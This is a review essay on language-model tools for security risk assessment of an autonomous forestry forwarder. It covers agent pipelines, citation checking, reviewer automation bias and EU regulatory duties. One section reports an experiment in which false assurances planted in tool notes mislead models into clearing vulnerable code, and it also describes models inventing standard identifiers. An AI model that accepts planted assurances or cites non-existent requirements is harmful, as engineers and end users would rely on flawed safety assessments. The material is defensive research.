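The intake agent is instructed to flag ambiguous answers instead of guessing. The company mentioned its work with hospitals but not HIPAA, the American law on health data, so the agent recorded HIPAA as "unconfirmed" and left the decision to a person. If it had guessed wrong, the later agents would have assessed the company against the wrong obligations.

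The rule still depends on a language model detecting ambiguity, and the researchers do not report how many unclear answers it missed. Ordinary code can do part of this job. In the forwarder's profile, "source of position data" could be a required field that accepts only a reference to a specification or the word "unconfirmed". The program would then stop if the field were empty, even if the model had missed the gap.

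### Looking up every citation

The model often cited the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, a numbered catalogue of security outcomes from the US standards institute, and the CIS Benchmarks, guides to secure settings, to support its findings. Some of the numbers it cited did not exist. Gupta and colleagues point out that one bad citation is enough to make a practitioner distrust the whole report.

Their remedy first retrieves the relevant framework text and puts it into the agent's prompt, with an instruction to cite nothing else. After the agent runs, a program compares every identifier in the output with the stored text and sends any without a match to a person instead of printing it in the report. In the full assessment, the program caught seven identifiers that the model had invented despite the instruction. The paper does not give the total number of citations, so the error rate is unknown.

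A lookup like this takes almost no computation and gives the same result every time, but it shows only that an identifier exists. In IEC 62443, for example, requirement SR 3.1 concerns the integrity of communications. If a draft for the forwarder cites SR 3.19, the program flags it because there is no such requirement. If the draft cites SR 3.1 as the reason for a lock on the cab door, the citation passes, and someone has to compare the text of the requirement with the claim to find the error.

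The store also has to contain the right edition. The 2024 edition of the NIST framework changed many identifiers, so a program that has only one edition can flag a correct reference to the other as invented.

Hammad and colleagues provide the better evidence that such checks work. They compared their AUTOSAR tool with a plain model and with ordinary retrieval. The tool's filter and checks removed the invented connections. Gupta and colleagues report what their check caught but made no such comparison.

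### Against three practitioners

Three practitioners with the CISSP, a widely held security certificate, independently assessed the same company, each taking about 16 hours. The system took 14 minutes and 38 seconds on an RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. That time excludes human review of the report.

The system listed seven main risks, such as missing security policies, weak authentication and an inadequate incident response plan. All three practitioners had found four of the seven, two had found the cloud and supplier risks, and one had found the firewall risk. So the list contained no false alarms, but it also added nothing new, whereas the models in the Italian study added risks that the original analysts had missed.

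Gupta and colleagues then compared severity ratings. Seven risks and three practitioners give 21 pairs of ratings, of which 18 (86%) matched. But the practitioners had flagged these risks only 17 times in total (4 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1), so at least one match must involve a practitioner who had not reported the risk. The researchers may have asked for the missing ratings later, but they do not describe this.

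Some agreement would also occur by chance. The system rated the likelihood and impact of its main risks only as high or medium, never as low. Two people who picked between those labels at random, in the same proportions as the system, would agree 51% to 59% of the time. The result is clearly better than that, but with 21 pairs the true rate could lie between about 64% and 97%, even if the pairs were independent. The researchers did not measure how often the practitioners agreed with one another, so they call the agreement figure "directional, not precise." If the practitioners matched one another only 70% of the time, a system could hardly be expected to do much better.

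The practitioners identified 13 different risks between them, and the system found 12. The paper describes the missing one as two separate findings. One practitioner visited the office and noticed a problem with access to the server room, and another tested the systems by hand and found a wrong setting. If these count as two risks, the system found 11 of 13. The score also depends on how generously the researchers matched the lists, because a heading as broad as "Data Security & Privacy" could cover many specific findings.

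Neither of the missed risks appeared in the questionnaire, so no check on the text could have revealed them. The same would happen with a forwarder. If the base station's cabinet has no lock and no document mentions this, even the most careful pipeline will produce a consistent, correctly referenced assessment that omits the missing lock.

The practitioners gave the report average marks of 4.2 out of 5 for clarity and 4.0 for usefulness. Three whole-number marks can't average 4.2, so the practitioners must have given fractions or several marks each. Their main complaint was that the 90-day plan was too optimistic for a company with no IT staff. The marks apply to one office-based company, where the system never had to trace an attack through to a moving machine and an injured person, so a manufacturer can learn little from them about the rows that matter most in its own assessment.

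### Five invented companies and a memory setting

To see whether the approach would work elsewhere, Gupta and colleagues made up profiles of five companies, including a manufacturer with 40 employees. They gave these to two local models, the general model Mistral-7B and the security model from the main study, running on a Tesla T4, an older server card with about 15 gigabytes of memory. In this test, each model worked alone and listed three threats per run.

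Mistral-7B listed "Unauthorized Access" first for all five companies, usually followed by "Data Breach". For the manufacturer, the security model listed weaknesses in factory sensors and poor separation between networks, which an engineer could follow up. For the finance and software companies, it listed unauthorised access to personal data, a data breach and denial of service, which is hardly more specific than Mistral's answer. Gupta and colleagues' own examples therefore only partly support their conclusion that fine-tuning fixes the problem of generic answers, which the forestry experts also complained about.

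The comparison does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning either. According to its Ollama download page, *CybersecurityRiskAnalyst*, the security model is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a built-in prompt that casts it as a risk specialist. The two models therefore differ in origin and instructions as well as training. A fair test would compare the security model with the Llama model it was made from, using the same prompt.

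The security model's answers also varied more. Each of three runs listed three threats, and the nine entries for a single company had between six and nine different titles. Some of these must be the same threat in other words, but a team that runs the model only once would probably miss threats that a second run would have listed. Gupta and colleagues recommend several runs, which gives the reviewer a longer list to merge and check.

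The number of runs is unclear. Five companies with three runs each would make 15 runs per model and 30 in total, but the paper reports 30 per model. All the runs finished.

None of the 30 attempts to run all six agents on the T4 finished. The context window was 4,096 tokens, as in the forestry tool, and by the third or fourth agent the shared record no longer fitted. On the RTX 4090, the window was 128,000 tokens and this problem did not occur.

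The 4,096-token limit was a default setting, though Gupta and colleagues treat it as a limit of the hardware. The models ran in Ollama, whose manual page *Context length* gives this default for graphics cards with less than 24 gigabytes of memory and explains how to change it. The T4 probably had enough memory for a longer window. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model of this generation needs about an eighth of a megabyte per token at 16 bits, so 32,000 tokens take about 4 gigabytes. The model itself takes 4.7 gigabytes, which brings the total to less than 9 of the card's 15. The record outgrew 4,096 tokens only halfway through the process, so 32,000 would probably have been enough.

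The failure was at least visible, because no report came out. Some software shortens an overlong prompt by cutting off the oldest text. The later agents would then work without the company profile and still write a fluent report. A program can prevent this by counting the tokens before each call and stopping if they exceed the model's limit. A team with modest hardware should have this check before it relies on any result.

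### Rules for the structure, a model for the explanation

The Gothenburg tool instead starts from a finished TARA and writes a review of it for a cybersecurity engineer. This is close to the critic role that the forestry experts preferred for a model. Each revision of an assessment needs another check for missing entries, broken links and contradictions, often across files from several teams.

*LLM-Assisted TARA* divides this work between ordinary code and a language model. The files are in XML, a text format with labelled fields, so the code can apply a fixed checklist for completeness and traceability (whether each item links to the items it depends on). The language model then receives the file's contents, the checklist results and passages from a store of reference documents. It explains the findings and comments on questions that require some understanding of the text, such as whether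 two statements are consistent.

The forwarder's row from the first section shows where fixed rules help and where they don't. The table's examples are illustrative, and recalculation is an obvious addition to the checks described for the two systems.

| Automatic check | Error it catches | Error it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields | No reason given for retaining a risk | A reason that makes no sense |
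| Links between items | A threat scenario without an attack path | A threat, such as jamming, that nobody listed |
| Recalculation | 12 points entered as medium feasibility | "Moderate" window of opportunity that should be "difficult" |
| Identifier lookup | A requirement number that does not exist | A real requirement that does not fit the claim |

Finding the errors in the middle column is tedious for a person but trivial for a program. The items in the last column require knowledge of the machine.

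The thesis compared the tool's findings with those of experts at successive stages of refinement. The abstract gives four percentages but no sample size. The smallest sample that fits all four is 27 items, and the counts in the table are inferred from that number.

| | First stage | Last stage | Range compatible with the last result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts | 51.9% (14 of 27) | 74.1% (20 of 27) | 54% to 89% |
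| Correct verdicts | 70.4% (19 of 27) | 88.9% (24 of 27) | 71% to 98% |

If there were 27 items, the improvement in verdicts amounts to five items. On at least four items, the tool also reached the correct verdict but did not count as agreeing with the experts, possibly because it gave reasons they did not accept. This kind of error is awkward for a reviewer, because a correct verdict makes a bad explanation easier to trust.

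More importantly, the developers probably tuned the tool on the same items they used to test it. The abstract describes a single "iterative expert-driven process", and the first and last percentages both fit a total of 27 items. If so, the 88.9% shows how well the tool does on files whose faults its developers had already studied, and the tool would probably do worse on a new project. A manufacturer can avoid this problem by setting aside some finished assessments and running the tool on them once, after all the adjustments.

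It would also help to know whether the remaining errors were good entries rejected or faulty entries passed, since the accuracy figure counts both the same way. An engineer loses a few minutes on each good entry the tool wrongly rejects, but may never look at a faulty one it passes.

According to the thesis, an expert still has to judge criteria that depend on the circumstances of the project, the system's architecture or evidence outside the file. For the forwarder, this would include whether the drawing shows every radio link, whether the message encryption assumed in the assessment is switched on, and whether anyone has tested the comparison between satellite position and wheel distance. A TARA can refer to all of these correctly and still describe the machine incorrectly.

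*A Two-Stage LLM System for Automated Compliance Checking* (Ahola, Ginzboorg and colleagues, 2026) reverses this division of labour. The project, in which the lift manufacturer KONE took part, concerns the part of IEC 62443 on components. A language model labels each item on an audit checklist by comparing it with the evidence, and a fixed rule turns the labels into a decision on each requirement. When the researchers repeated a test on two components already certified to SL 2, 99% of the labels were the same. This shows that the system is consistent, but not that its labels are correct.

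The system was stricter than both human auditors and the same kind of model deciding directly. The way the rule combines labels could explain this. Suppose a requirement has ten checklist items, all of which must be met, and the model wrongly rejects 2% of items. The chance that a sound component fails the requirement is then 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, and someone has to read the resulting false alarms. Ahola and colleagues used GPT-5 mini, which runs only on outside servers, so the result would need repeating with a local model.

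### Whether a model reviewer accepts too much from other tools

The language model in the TARA reviewer reads the results of the fixed rules before it writes its comments. In the six-agent system, every agent reads the others' output. Both designs work well only if the model detects errors in its input.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested this on program code. They asked models whether code was vulnerable, using functions with a known security flaw and the repaired version of each. The models also received notes from an analysis program. In some cases the notes were true, but in others the researchers had planted a false assurance that a missing check existed or a false alarm that an existing check was missing. A careful reader could have refuted either kind of false note by looking at the code.

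One DeepSeek model found 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes about the flaw, but only 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. It cleared more of the repaired functions when the notes contained a false alarm (79%) than when they were true (67%), apparently because the alarm made the model look for the check, which it then found. It disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%.

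To compare models that differ in how readily they call code vulnerable, Liu and Gao measured how far each kind of false note moved the verdicts in its own direction:

assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)

alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)

asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

They calculated the first shift on vulnerable functions and the second on repaired ones. An asymmetry of zero would mean that models follow both kinds of false note equally. The asymmetry averaged 0.16 across seven further models from four companies and was positive for six of them. The worst affected, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, detected real flaws 19 percentage points less often.

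Nobody has run this experiment on a TARA, where a model has a whole file of statements instead of one short function. But risk assessments are full of assurances, such as "this interface is isolated" or "the supplier encrypts these messages". Gupta and colleagues think the most dangerous weakness of their system is that it writes just as convincingly when a company overstates its protections. Their agents do not question inconsistent answers as a human assessor would. Gupta and colleagues also warn that an insider could hide a weakness this way.

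A pass from a fixed rule is another assurance. The rule may be right that a threat has a treatment attached, but the model may still infer that the treatment works. Wording the result narrowly ("a treatment is present; nobody has checked whether it is adequate") would be safer than sending the model a list of passes. The expert should see the rule's own result as well as the model's account of it. Some results could be kept from the model with little loss, since true notes improved the audits in Liu and Gao's study by only about 2 percentage points.

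Instructions to be more careful did not solve the problem. The best one, which presented each assurance as a claim to verify, raised accuracy by 18 points on the functions the researchers had used to select it. On new functions the gain was 8 points and could have been due to chance. The Gothenburg percentages carry the same risk of overstatement, but in this study the researchers checked for it.

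A separate checking step worked better. In one call, the model compared each note with the code and labelled it confirmed, refuted or unclear. In a second call, it made the decision with the refuted notes listed as refuted. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised the DeepSeek model's detection rate when it was given false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model improved only from 78% to 84%, which could again have been due to chance. In development, removing the refuted notes had helped less than showing them.

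A TARA reviewer could copy this step, but it would get many more "unclear" answers. A model can look for a missing check in the code it is given, but the evidence that a forwarder's supplier encrypts its messages may be in a contract or test report that the model never receives. The program should put the unclear entries in the expert's queue, along with the unmatched citations, and not let the model settle them.

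## Who should analyse first, the expert or the model

An automatic check can't detect a threat that appears in neither the assessment nor the documents, so a person has to think of it. Siddique, an independent researcher, argued in March 2026 that people are less likely to think of such a threat once they have read a model's draft. In his view, a plausible but incomplete list narrows what the reviewer looks for, even if every entry is correct. He calls this the competence shadow.

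Most of the tools described so far write first, and an expert then reviews the output. If Siddique is right, a diligent reviewer could produce a worse assessment with such a tool than without it.

### How a draft could narrow the search

Siddique describes four mechanisms. In the first, which he calls scope framing, the model's draft sets the categories the reviewer thinks in. His example is a robot that cares for elderly people at home. A model trained on general robotics literature might organise the hazards around mechanical failures and collisions, and a reviewer who follows that scheme may never ask how someone with dementia would respond to the robot.

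The draft also changes how reviewers spend their time, which Siddique calls attention allocation bias. Checking a list has a clear end and shows progress, while searching for missing items may turn up nothing. He estimates that reviewers put 60 to 70% of their effort into checking and the rest into searching.

The model's list of hazards affects how confident reviewers are in their own ideas. An engineer who thinks of a hazard is reassured if the model also lists it, but if it doesn't, she may doubt herself and drop the hazard.

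When managers see a model draft an analysis in minutes, they shorten the schedule for the whole job. The finished document doesn't show which hazards are missing, so the shorter schedule seems to work, and they may shorten it again.

### Four ways to divide the work

These mechanisms depend on who sees what, and when. Siddique compares four arrangements:

- **Serial dependency.** The model drafts and the expert reviews the draft. All four mechanisms can operate. Siddique considers this the usual arrangement in research and industry.
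- **Independent analysis.** The experts and the model each analyse the system without seeing one another's work, and a lead analyst merges the results. Only time compression remains.
- **Tool augmentation.** The experts do all the safety reasoning. The model fills in templates, formats tables and cross-references the standard.
- **Human-initiated exploration.** The expert completes an analysis, then gives it to the model and asks what is missing. This is close to the critic's role that the forestry experts preferred. Time compression can still affect the expert's first analysis, and confidence asymmetry the revision.

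Siddique measures quality as the share of all real safety issues that end up in the final analysis. In his example, an expert working alone finds 85% of them (*h* = 0.85) and the model alone finds 65% (*m* = 0.65). For serial dependency with one reviewer, he calculates:

quality = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *a* × *t* × *h*

The reviewer keeps everything the model found and adds some of what it missed. The factor *a* is the share of their usual ability to find other issues that reviewers retain after reading the draft. In Siddique's calculation, reviewers still consider 80% of the possible issues despite the draft's framing, spend 30% of their effort searching, and keep 70% of the findings that the model doesn't share, so *a* = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168. The factor *t* is the share of the normal time that managers allow, which is 0.6 here (24 hours instead of 40). The result is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.168 ×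 0.6 × 0.85, or 68%.

Without any of these effects, the same formula gives 95%. Adding them one at a time lowers the result to 89% with framing, then 72% with attention, 70% with confidence and 68% with time. Most of the loss therefore comes from the attention effect, which assumes that reviewers search with only 30% of their effort.

For independent analysis by *k* experts and one model, the formula is:

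quality = 1 − *r* × *b* − (1 − *r*) × (1 − *h*)ᵏ × (1 − *m*)

Here *r* (0.3) is how much the analysts' omissions overlap, and *b* (0.4) is the chance that they all share a blind spot. With three experts, the result is 88%.

Under tool augmentation, the only danger is that some of the core reasoning slips into the model's share of the work:

quality = *h* × (1 − *e* × *d*)

With a 3% chance of such a slip (*e*) affecting half of the issues (*d*), quality is 84%, just below the expert alone.

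Human-initiated exploration starts from the expert's full 85% and adds some of what the model finds:

quality = *h* + (1 − *h*) × *c* × (1 − *s*) × *m*

The expert accepts 70% of the model's valid suggestions (*c* = 0.7). The expert's analysis also limits what the model suggests (*s* = 0.3), because a model given a finished list tends to stay within the list's categories. This gives 90%, the best result of the four.

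### Checking the arithmetic

Siddique acknowledges that the parameters are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety engineering, but says his conclusions hold across a wide range of values. For serial dependency, a reviewed draft matches the expert working alone if *a* × *t* is about 0.67, meaning reviewers keep two-thirds of their ability to find what the model missed. Siddique's values leave them with a tenth. The true figure could be much higher and the draft would still do harm, but he has no data to show whether real reviewers keep a tenth of their ability or nine-tenths.

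He also derives the ability a model needs before serial dependency is at least as good as the expert alone:

*m* ≥ *h* × (1 − *a* × *t*) / (1 − *a* × *t* × *h*)

He gives the threshold as 0.74, but it should be 0.84 based on his numbers. A model that finds 74% of the issues would lead to a quality of only 76%. The correction strengthens his case, because the model then has to be almost as good as the expert.

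Some models may already be good enough at finding issues to meet Siddique's condition. In the Italian study, GPT-4 with retrieval found slightly more of the real risks than the human analysts did. But about half of its reports were false, and none of his formulas account for false alarms, so a model that called everything a risk would score 100%. Reviewers have to read and reject false alarms, which leaves them less time to search for missing issues.

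The 88% for independent analysis comes almost entirely from using three experts, while the other figures assume one. The same formula gives three experts about 88% even without the model. For one expert and the model, it gives 84%, slightly less than the 85% for the expert alone. That can't be right, because the merged analysis contains everything the expert found. The error arises because Siddique subtracts shared blind spots from the figure for independent analysis but not from the figure for the expert alone.

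The comparison would be fairer if serial dependency also had three reviewers. Its quality would then rise from 68% to 73%, so independent analysis would keep most of its lead.

Siddique's treatment of time is a bigger problem. He writes in his definitions that time compression also affects independent analysis and human-initiated exploration, but he leaves it out of both formulas. The table recalculates everything for a single expert and multiplies *h* by *t* throughout, as he does for serial dependency. He considers the 15% reduction typical of independent analysis.

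| | As published | One expert, full time | 15% less time | 40% less time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 85% | 85% | 72% | 51% |
| Serial dependency | 68% | 70% | 69% | 68% |
| Independent analysis | 88% | 84% | 81% | 76% |
| Tool augmentation | 84% | 84% | 71% | 50% |
| Human-initiated exploration | 90% | 90% | 81% | 67% |

With full time, human-initiated exploration is 20 percentage points better than serial dependency, but with 40% less time it is slightly worse. The published comparison gave the expert in human-initiated exploration more time than the reviewer in serial dependency, so part of the apparent effect of order is due to the difference in time.

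The last column probably overstates the loss. Experts tend to find the obvious issues first, so cutting the last 40% of their time should lose less than 40% of the findings. A team limited to 24 hours either way should still compare the reviewed draft with what its expert could find in 24 hours, not in 40. The right-hand columns are the relevant ones for teams short of experts.

Two of Siddique's assumptions also favour human-initiated exploration. Apart from the limiting effect of the expert's list, he assumes that the model is as good at finding what the expert missed as at finding anything else. In practice, the issues an experienced assessor misses are often specific to the machine, and the forestry tool's answers were weakest on such details.

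The model may also agree too readily to be a good critic. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) describes the tendency of language models to agree with users and reinforce their existing beliefs. An engineer who gives the model a finished table and asks whether it is complete may simply be told that it is thorough. Asking for five missing threats would at least require specific suggestions, though some would probably be included only to reach five.

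### When correcting the model takes more effort

Siddique's main evidence that the arrangement matters is a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants. On tasks beyond the AI's abilities, the consultants' performance fell by 19 percentage points when they used it. But this is a difference between kinds of task rather than ways of working, and it fits the simpler explanation that people do worse when they get bad advice.

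A larger experiment did vary how people reviewed suggestions. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people in the United States each check ten carbon dioxide figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers actually controlled these suggestions, and they varied whether the first three were right, whether participants who flagged an error also had to correct it, and whether good work earned a bonus.

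Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged were less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions. A bonus had no consistent effect. Participants had the correct figure in a table in front of them, so they didn't lack the knowledge to reject a wrong suggestion, but agreeing with it was less work.

A tool for risk assessments can easily have the same flaw. If approving a row takes one click but rejecting it requires a written explanation, a tired reviewer has a reason to approve. Asking for a short reason either way would remove the difference but slow the review.

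The strongest predictor of performance was the participants' attitude to AI, which Beck and colleagues had measured in a survey a week earlier. Sceptical participants detected errors more reliably and were more accurate overall, while those who favoured automation relied on it too much. By that measure, the forestry experts were well suited to review the generated document, since none of them trusted it. However, the researchers could not assign attitudes at random. Sceptics may also be more careful in general, in which case telling an enthusiastic reviewer to be sceptical might not help much.

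Most of the participants were presumably not experts in emissions reporting, and they had no stake in the results. They only had to judge a suggestion, whereas the problem Siddique describes is finding something that the AI has left out.

### Pathologists who changed a correct answer

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 people who worked in pathology, 15 of whom had more than 15 years of experience. The participants estimated what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an estimate from an image-recognition program. The program was accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, the participants had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

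With the program's help, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But pathologists often need to know only whether a sample contains at least 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one type of genetic test. On that question, participants switched to the program's answer in 67 of the 560 assisted estimates. They corrected a mistake in 29 cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38, so these switches made their answers slightly less accurate overall, even though the advice improved the average estimate.

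Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of 7%, close to the 6 to 11% in earlier medical studies. The rate is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the program was right, so the chance that an expert defers to the program when the expert is right and the program is wrong must be higher than 7%.

However, the program may not have caused all 38 changes. Pathologists often disagree about such images, and the same person may give a different answer two weeks later. The experiment had no group that repeated the task without the program, which would have shown how often pathologists change their answers anyway.

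The researchers also calculated how far each participant moved towards the advice:

reliance = |final − own| / (|final − advice| + |final − own|)

Reliance ranges from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), so someone who estimates 20% alone, sees advice of 40% and settles on 30% has a reliance of 0.5. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. Participants abandoned 19 correct judgements in each condition, but time pressure made those errors larger, raising their average size from 19.4 to 27.8 percentage points.

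Participants with more experience relied less on the program, with a difference of about 0.18 on this scale between the least and most experienced groups. Those who felt more confident while using the program relied on it more, so a reviewer's confidence in a draft is weak evidence that they have checked it well.

Every participant worked alone first and then with the program, so the study can't show which order is better. The program's answer was a percentage, which could only be too high or too low, whereas a risk assessment can also leave out a threat.

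### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing makes people think about a problem before they can accept a machine's answer, for example by requiring them to make their own decision first. Siddique cites Buçinca and colleagues, who found that cognitive forcing significantly reduces over-reliance on AI.

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed 37 studies of people using AI to analyse data and make decisions. They conclude that showing users a recommendation before they have formed a view makes them rely on it more. Letting users form a hypothesis first and then compare it with the AI's can help them use the AI more appropriately and decide more accurately. They add that experts usually start with an opinion, but most of the experiments they reviewed show the recommendation first.

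This supports human-initiated exploration, but people in the studies typically decide one case at a time, such as a diagnosis, and need only a moment to form a view. The equivalent for a forwarder is a complete assessment, which can take weeks. An assessor could instead work in smaller steps, for example by listing the threats to the position data before opening the model's list for that asset. That would take less time than a full analysis, but it wouldn't help with an asset that appears on neither list.

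Ziadeh and Knoche also tried to explain why some studies find automation bias and others don't. They count nine that found it, but the three groups they describe add up to ten. In five, online workers did tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether an offender would commit another crime. In two, domain experts did work unrelated to their usual jobs. The other three tested experts on tasks from their own work and found much weaker evidence of the bias. The four studies that found no automation bias also tested experts on their own kind of work.

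Professionals with a reason to care about the result may therefore resist bad advice better than Beck and colleagues' participants did. But the studies being compared also differ in their tasks, their AI systems and the quality of the advice. Studies with experts also tend to be small, so they can miss a modest effect. Even experts can accept bad output, as did the lawyers Ibrahim and colleagues mention, who submitted a court brief with six citations that a language model had invented.

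Security assessors usually care about their work, but other features of the job may increase their reliance on a model. Most of the studies that found automation bias involved predictions from incomplete information, and a risk assessment also predicts from incomplete information, namely what an unknown attacker might do to a machine that may not exist yet. Ziadeh and Knoche also report that people who search through large amounts of text or images get tired and may look only at what the AI has highlighted. Assessors working through a long threat table may do the same.

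### Checking security threats with a model's advice

One experiment comes close to a security assessor's work. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) is a registered report, published before the main data collection, that gives the plan and pilot results of a study on threat validation, in which an analyst decides whether the threats on a list are real. The researchers planned to recruit practitioners but ran the pilot with 41 master's students, who first had four and a half hours of training.

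The students assessed two software tasks: updating a shared code repository on GitHub and deploying a program on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers. For each task, they received ten threats, five real and five invented by the researchers. Some students could ask GPT-3.5 for advice, some had a data flow diagram of the system, and others had both or neither. The last column of the table combines the two kinds of correct decision, accepting a real threat and rejecting a false one.

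| Material besides the description | Real threats accepted (of 10) | False threats accepted (of 10) | Correct decisions (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Model | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Model and diagram | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

Students with the model recognised more of the real threats, but they also accepted more false ones. They accepted about 15 of the 20 threats on average, while students without the model accepted about 10. The model seems to have made students more willing to accept threats, with little or no improvement in their ability to tell real threats from false ones. Students with both the model and the diagram made barely more correct decisions than expected by chance.

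With the model's advice, students without the diagram kept two more real threats but also 1.6 more false ones. This may still be a good trade-off for a safety-critical machine, where missing a real threat matters more than keeping a false one. But a team could get a similar effect without a model by telling its reviewers to keep any threat they are unsure about.

All 21 students with access to the model took its first answer. Only two had practical security experience, and Mbaka and Tuma suggest this may explain why they accepted so many false threats. The students also seem to have valued the model's advice more where they were less able to check it. Fourteen found it useful for Kubernetes, compared with ten for GitHub. Most of the students in the pilot had used GitHub at work or in an internship but knew Kubernetes mainly from lectures, if at all.

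Each group had about ten students, so the differences could partly be due to chance. GPT-3.5 was also an old model by 2024, and a current one might give much better advice, at least on such common systems.

Mbaka (2025) has since summarised the main experiment's results on one slide, titled "Less is more", in *Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment; A Deep Dive*, a talk given in Venice in July 2025. Neither the model's advice nor the combination of model and diagram helped people validate threats. The slide omits the scores, the number of participants and whether they were practitioners. If the groups were small, the experiment may only have failed to detect a difference.

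A related experiment gives some reason to take the result seriously. *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats* (Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 98 students in two countries on a mixture of real and invented threats, without any advice from a model. Students who also had a sequence diagram, which shows the order of messages between components, considered the data flow diagram more useful, but it made no significant difference to how well they validated the threats. People can believe that an aid helps them when it doesn't, which is a reason for caution about the forestry experts' preference for a model as critic.

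Mbaka and Tuma tested whether advice helps people judge an existing list of threats. They did not ask anyone to find a missing threat, or compare assessors who saw the model's list before doing their own analysis with those who saw it afterwards. The case for security assessors going first therefore rests on experiments in other fields and on the fact that experts record their findings before the model can influence them. An expert who has time for a full analysis loses little by going first. It is much less clear what a team should do if its only security specialist has two days, because a rushed analysis followed by the model's suggestions may be no better than a model's draft reviewed by the specialist.

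## What European law and safety standards still require of people

A company that sells driverless forwarders in the EU must assess their security under the Machinery Regulation and the Cyber Resilience Act. Neither law prohibits the use of a language model, and the company may choose whether its specialist or the model works on the assessment first. However, the company cannot pass its responsibility for the result to the model.

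### Who assesses, who writes the file and who signs

The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), excludes forestry tractors covered by separate vehicle rules. A purpose-built forwarder carries logs and does not mainly pull equipment, so it normally counts as machinery.

Under the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer must "ensure that a risk assessment is carried out" and design the machine according to the results. This wording lets the manufacturer hire a consultant or use software. The assessment has to cover the machine's intended use and foreseeable misuse, the hazards, the severity and probability of injury, and the measures that remove or reduce each risk. The regulation sets no qualifications for the people who carry out the assessment and does not explicitly require an expert to review a draft.

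Several of its requirements concern attackers. Control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties", and a failed wireless link must not create a hazard. The manufacturer must also identify the software and data that are critical for safety, which for the forwarder include the position data, and protect them against corruption. The resulting list resembles the list of primary assets, where the forestry tool made its worst error.

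The company then draws up a technical file, which must contain, among other things:

- a full description of the machine and its intended use;
- documents that demonstrate how the company assessed the risks, with the safety requirements that apply, the measures taken against each risk and any risks that remain;
- drawings, test results and the technical standards applied;
- for a remotely driven or autonomous machine whose safety depends on sensor data, a description of the system's capabilities, its limitations, and how the company developed and tested it.

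The file does not have to name the tool that drafted the assessment. The machine itself, however, must record changes to its software and keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. A manufacturer could therefore meet the logging rules for the forwarder without keeping any record of how a model helped assess it.

Finally, someone signs the EU declaration of conformity on the manufacturer's behalf, giving their name and function. In it, the manufacturer states that it issues the declaration under its "sole responsibility". By drawing up the declaration, the manufacturer takes responsibility for the machine's compliance. The signatory need not be a security specialist, so the manufacturer has to make sure that the signatory relies on the work of someone who is.

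A manufacturer may appoint an authorised representative in the EU to keep documents and deal with authorities, but it cannot transfer to that representative the duty to design a safe machine or to draw up the technical file. A language model is not even a legal person, so it cannot take over either duty. Contracts can at most determine who pays afterwards, and the licences of open-weight models usually exclude any warranty, so a company that hosts one will probably have nobody to claim against.

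These duties can also fall on much smaller firms. A forestry contractor becomes the manufacturer of a modified machine if it fits a self-driving kit that the original manufacturer did not foresee and the change creates a new hazard that requires new protective devices. The contractor then needs its own assessment, file and declaration. Firms like this have the most to gain from a drafting tool, but they are probably the least able to check the draft.

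For most machines, nobody outside the company has to examine the assessment before sale. Some categories require an outside body, including systems with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. Manufacturers of devices that detect people can assess them internally only if they follow harmonised standards (European standards that the EU recognises for this purpose) that cover all the relevant requirements. If the drone used to monitor for workers is such a device, an outside assessor may well read the risk assessment and ask where it came from.

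### The Cyber Resilience Act and the dates

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network, including some remote data processing, according to the Budapest Business Journal's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The forwarder, its drone and its control room software are probably all covered. In Industrial Vehicle Technology International's *What the new cyber security regulations mean for OEMs*, a product security lead at the component supplier Danfoss points out that a signal on a machine's internal CAN bus is enough of a connection, so working far from the internet does not exempt farm and forestry machines.

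Under the Act, the manufacturer must assess the product's cybersecurity risks, include the assessment in the technical documentation, and keep the assessment up to date throughout the product's support period. As under the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer draws up the declaration and takes responsibility for compliance. One declaration can cover both laws.

Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer has had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. A full notification is due within 72 hours. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) adds that the final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available, or within a month for an incident. A current list of components, and of the functions that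 depend on them, will save time in the first 24 hours.

The table gives the dates as they stood in early October 2026.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | AI Act: measures to support staff's AI literacy (reworded in July 2026) |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: reporting of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| After 9 December 2026 | New product liability rules, for products first sold after this date |
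| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
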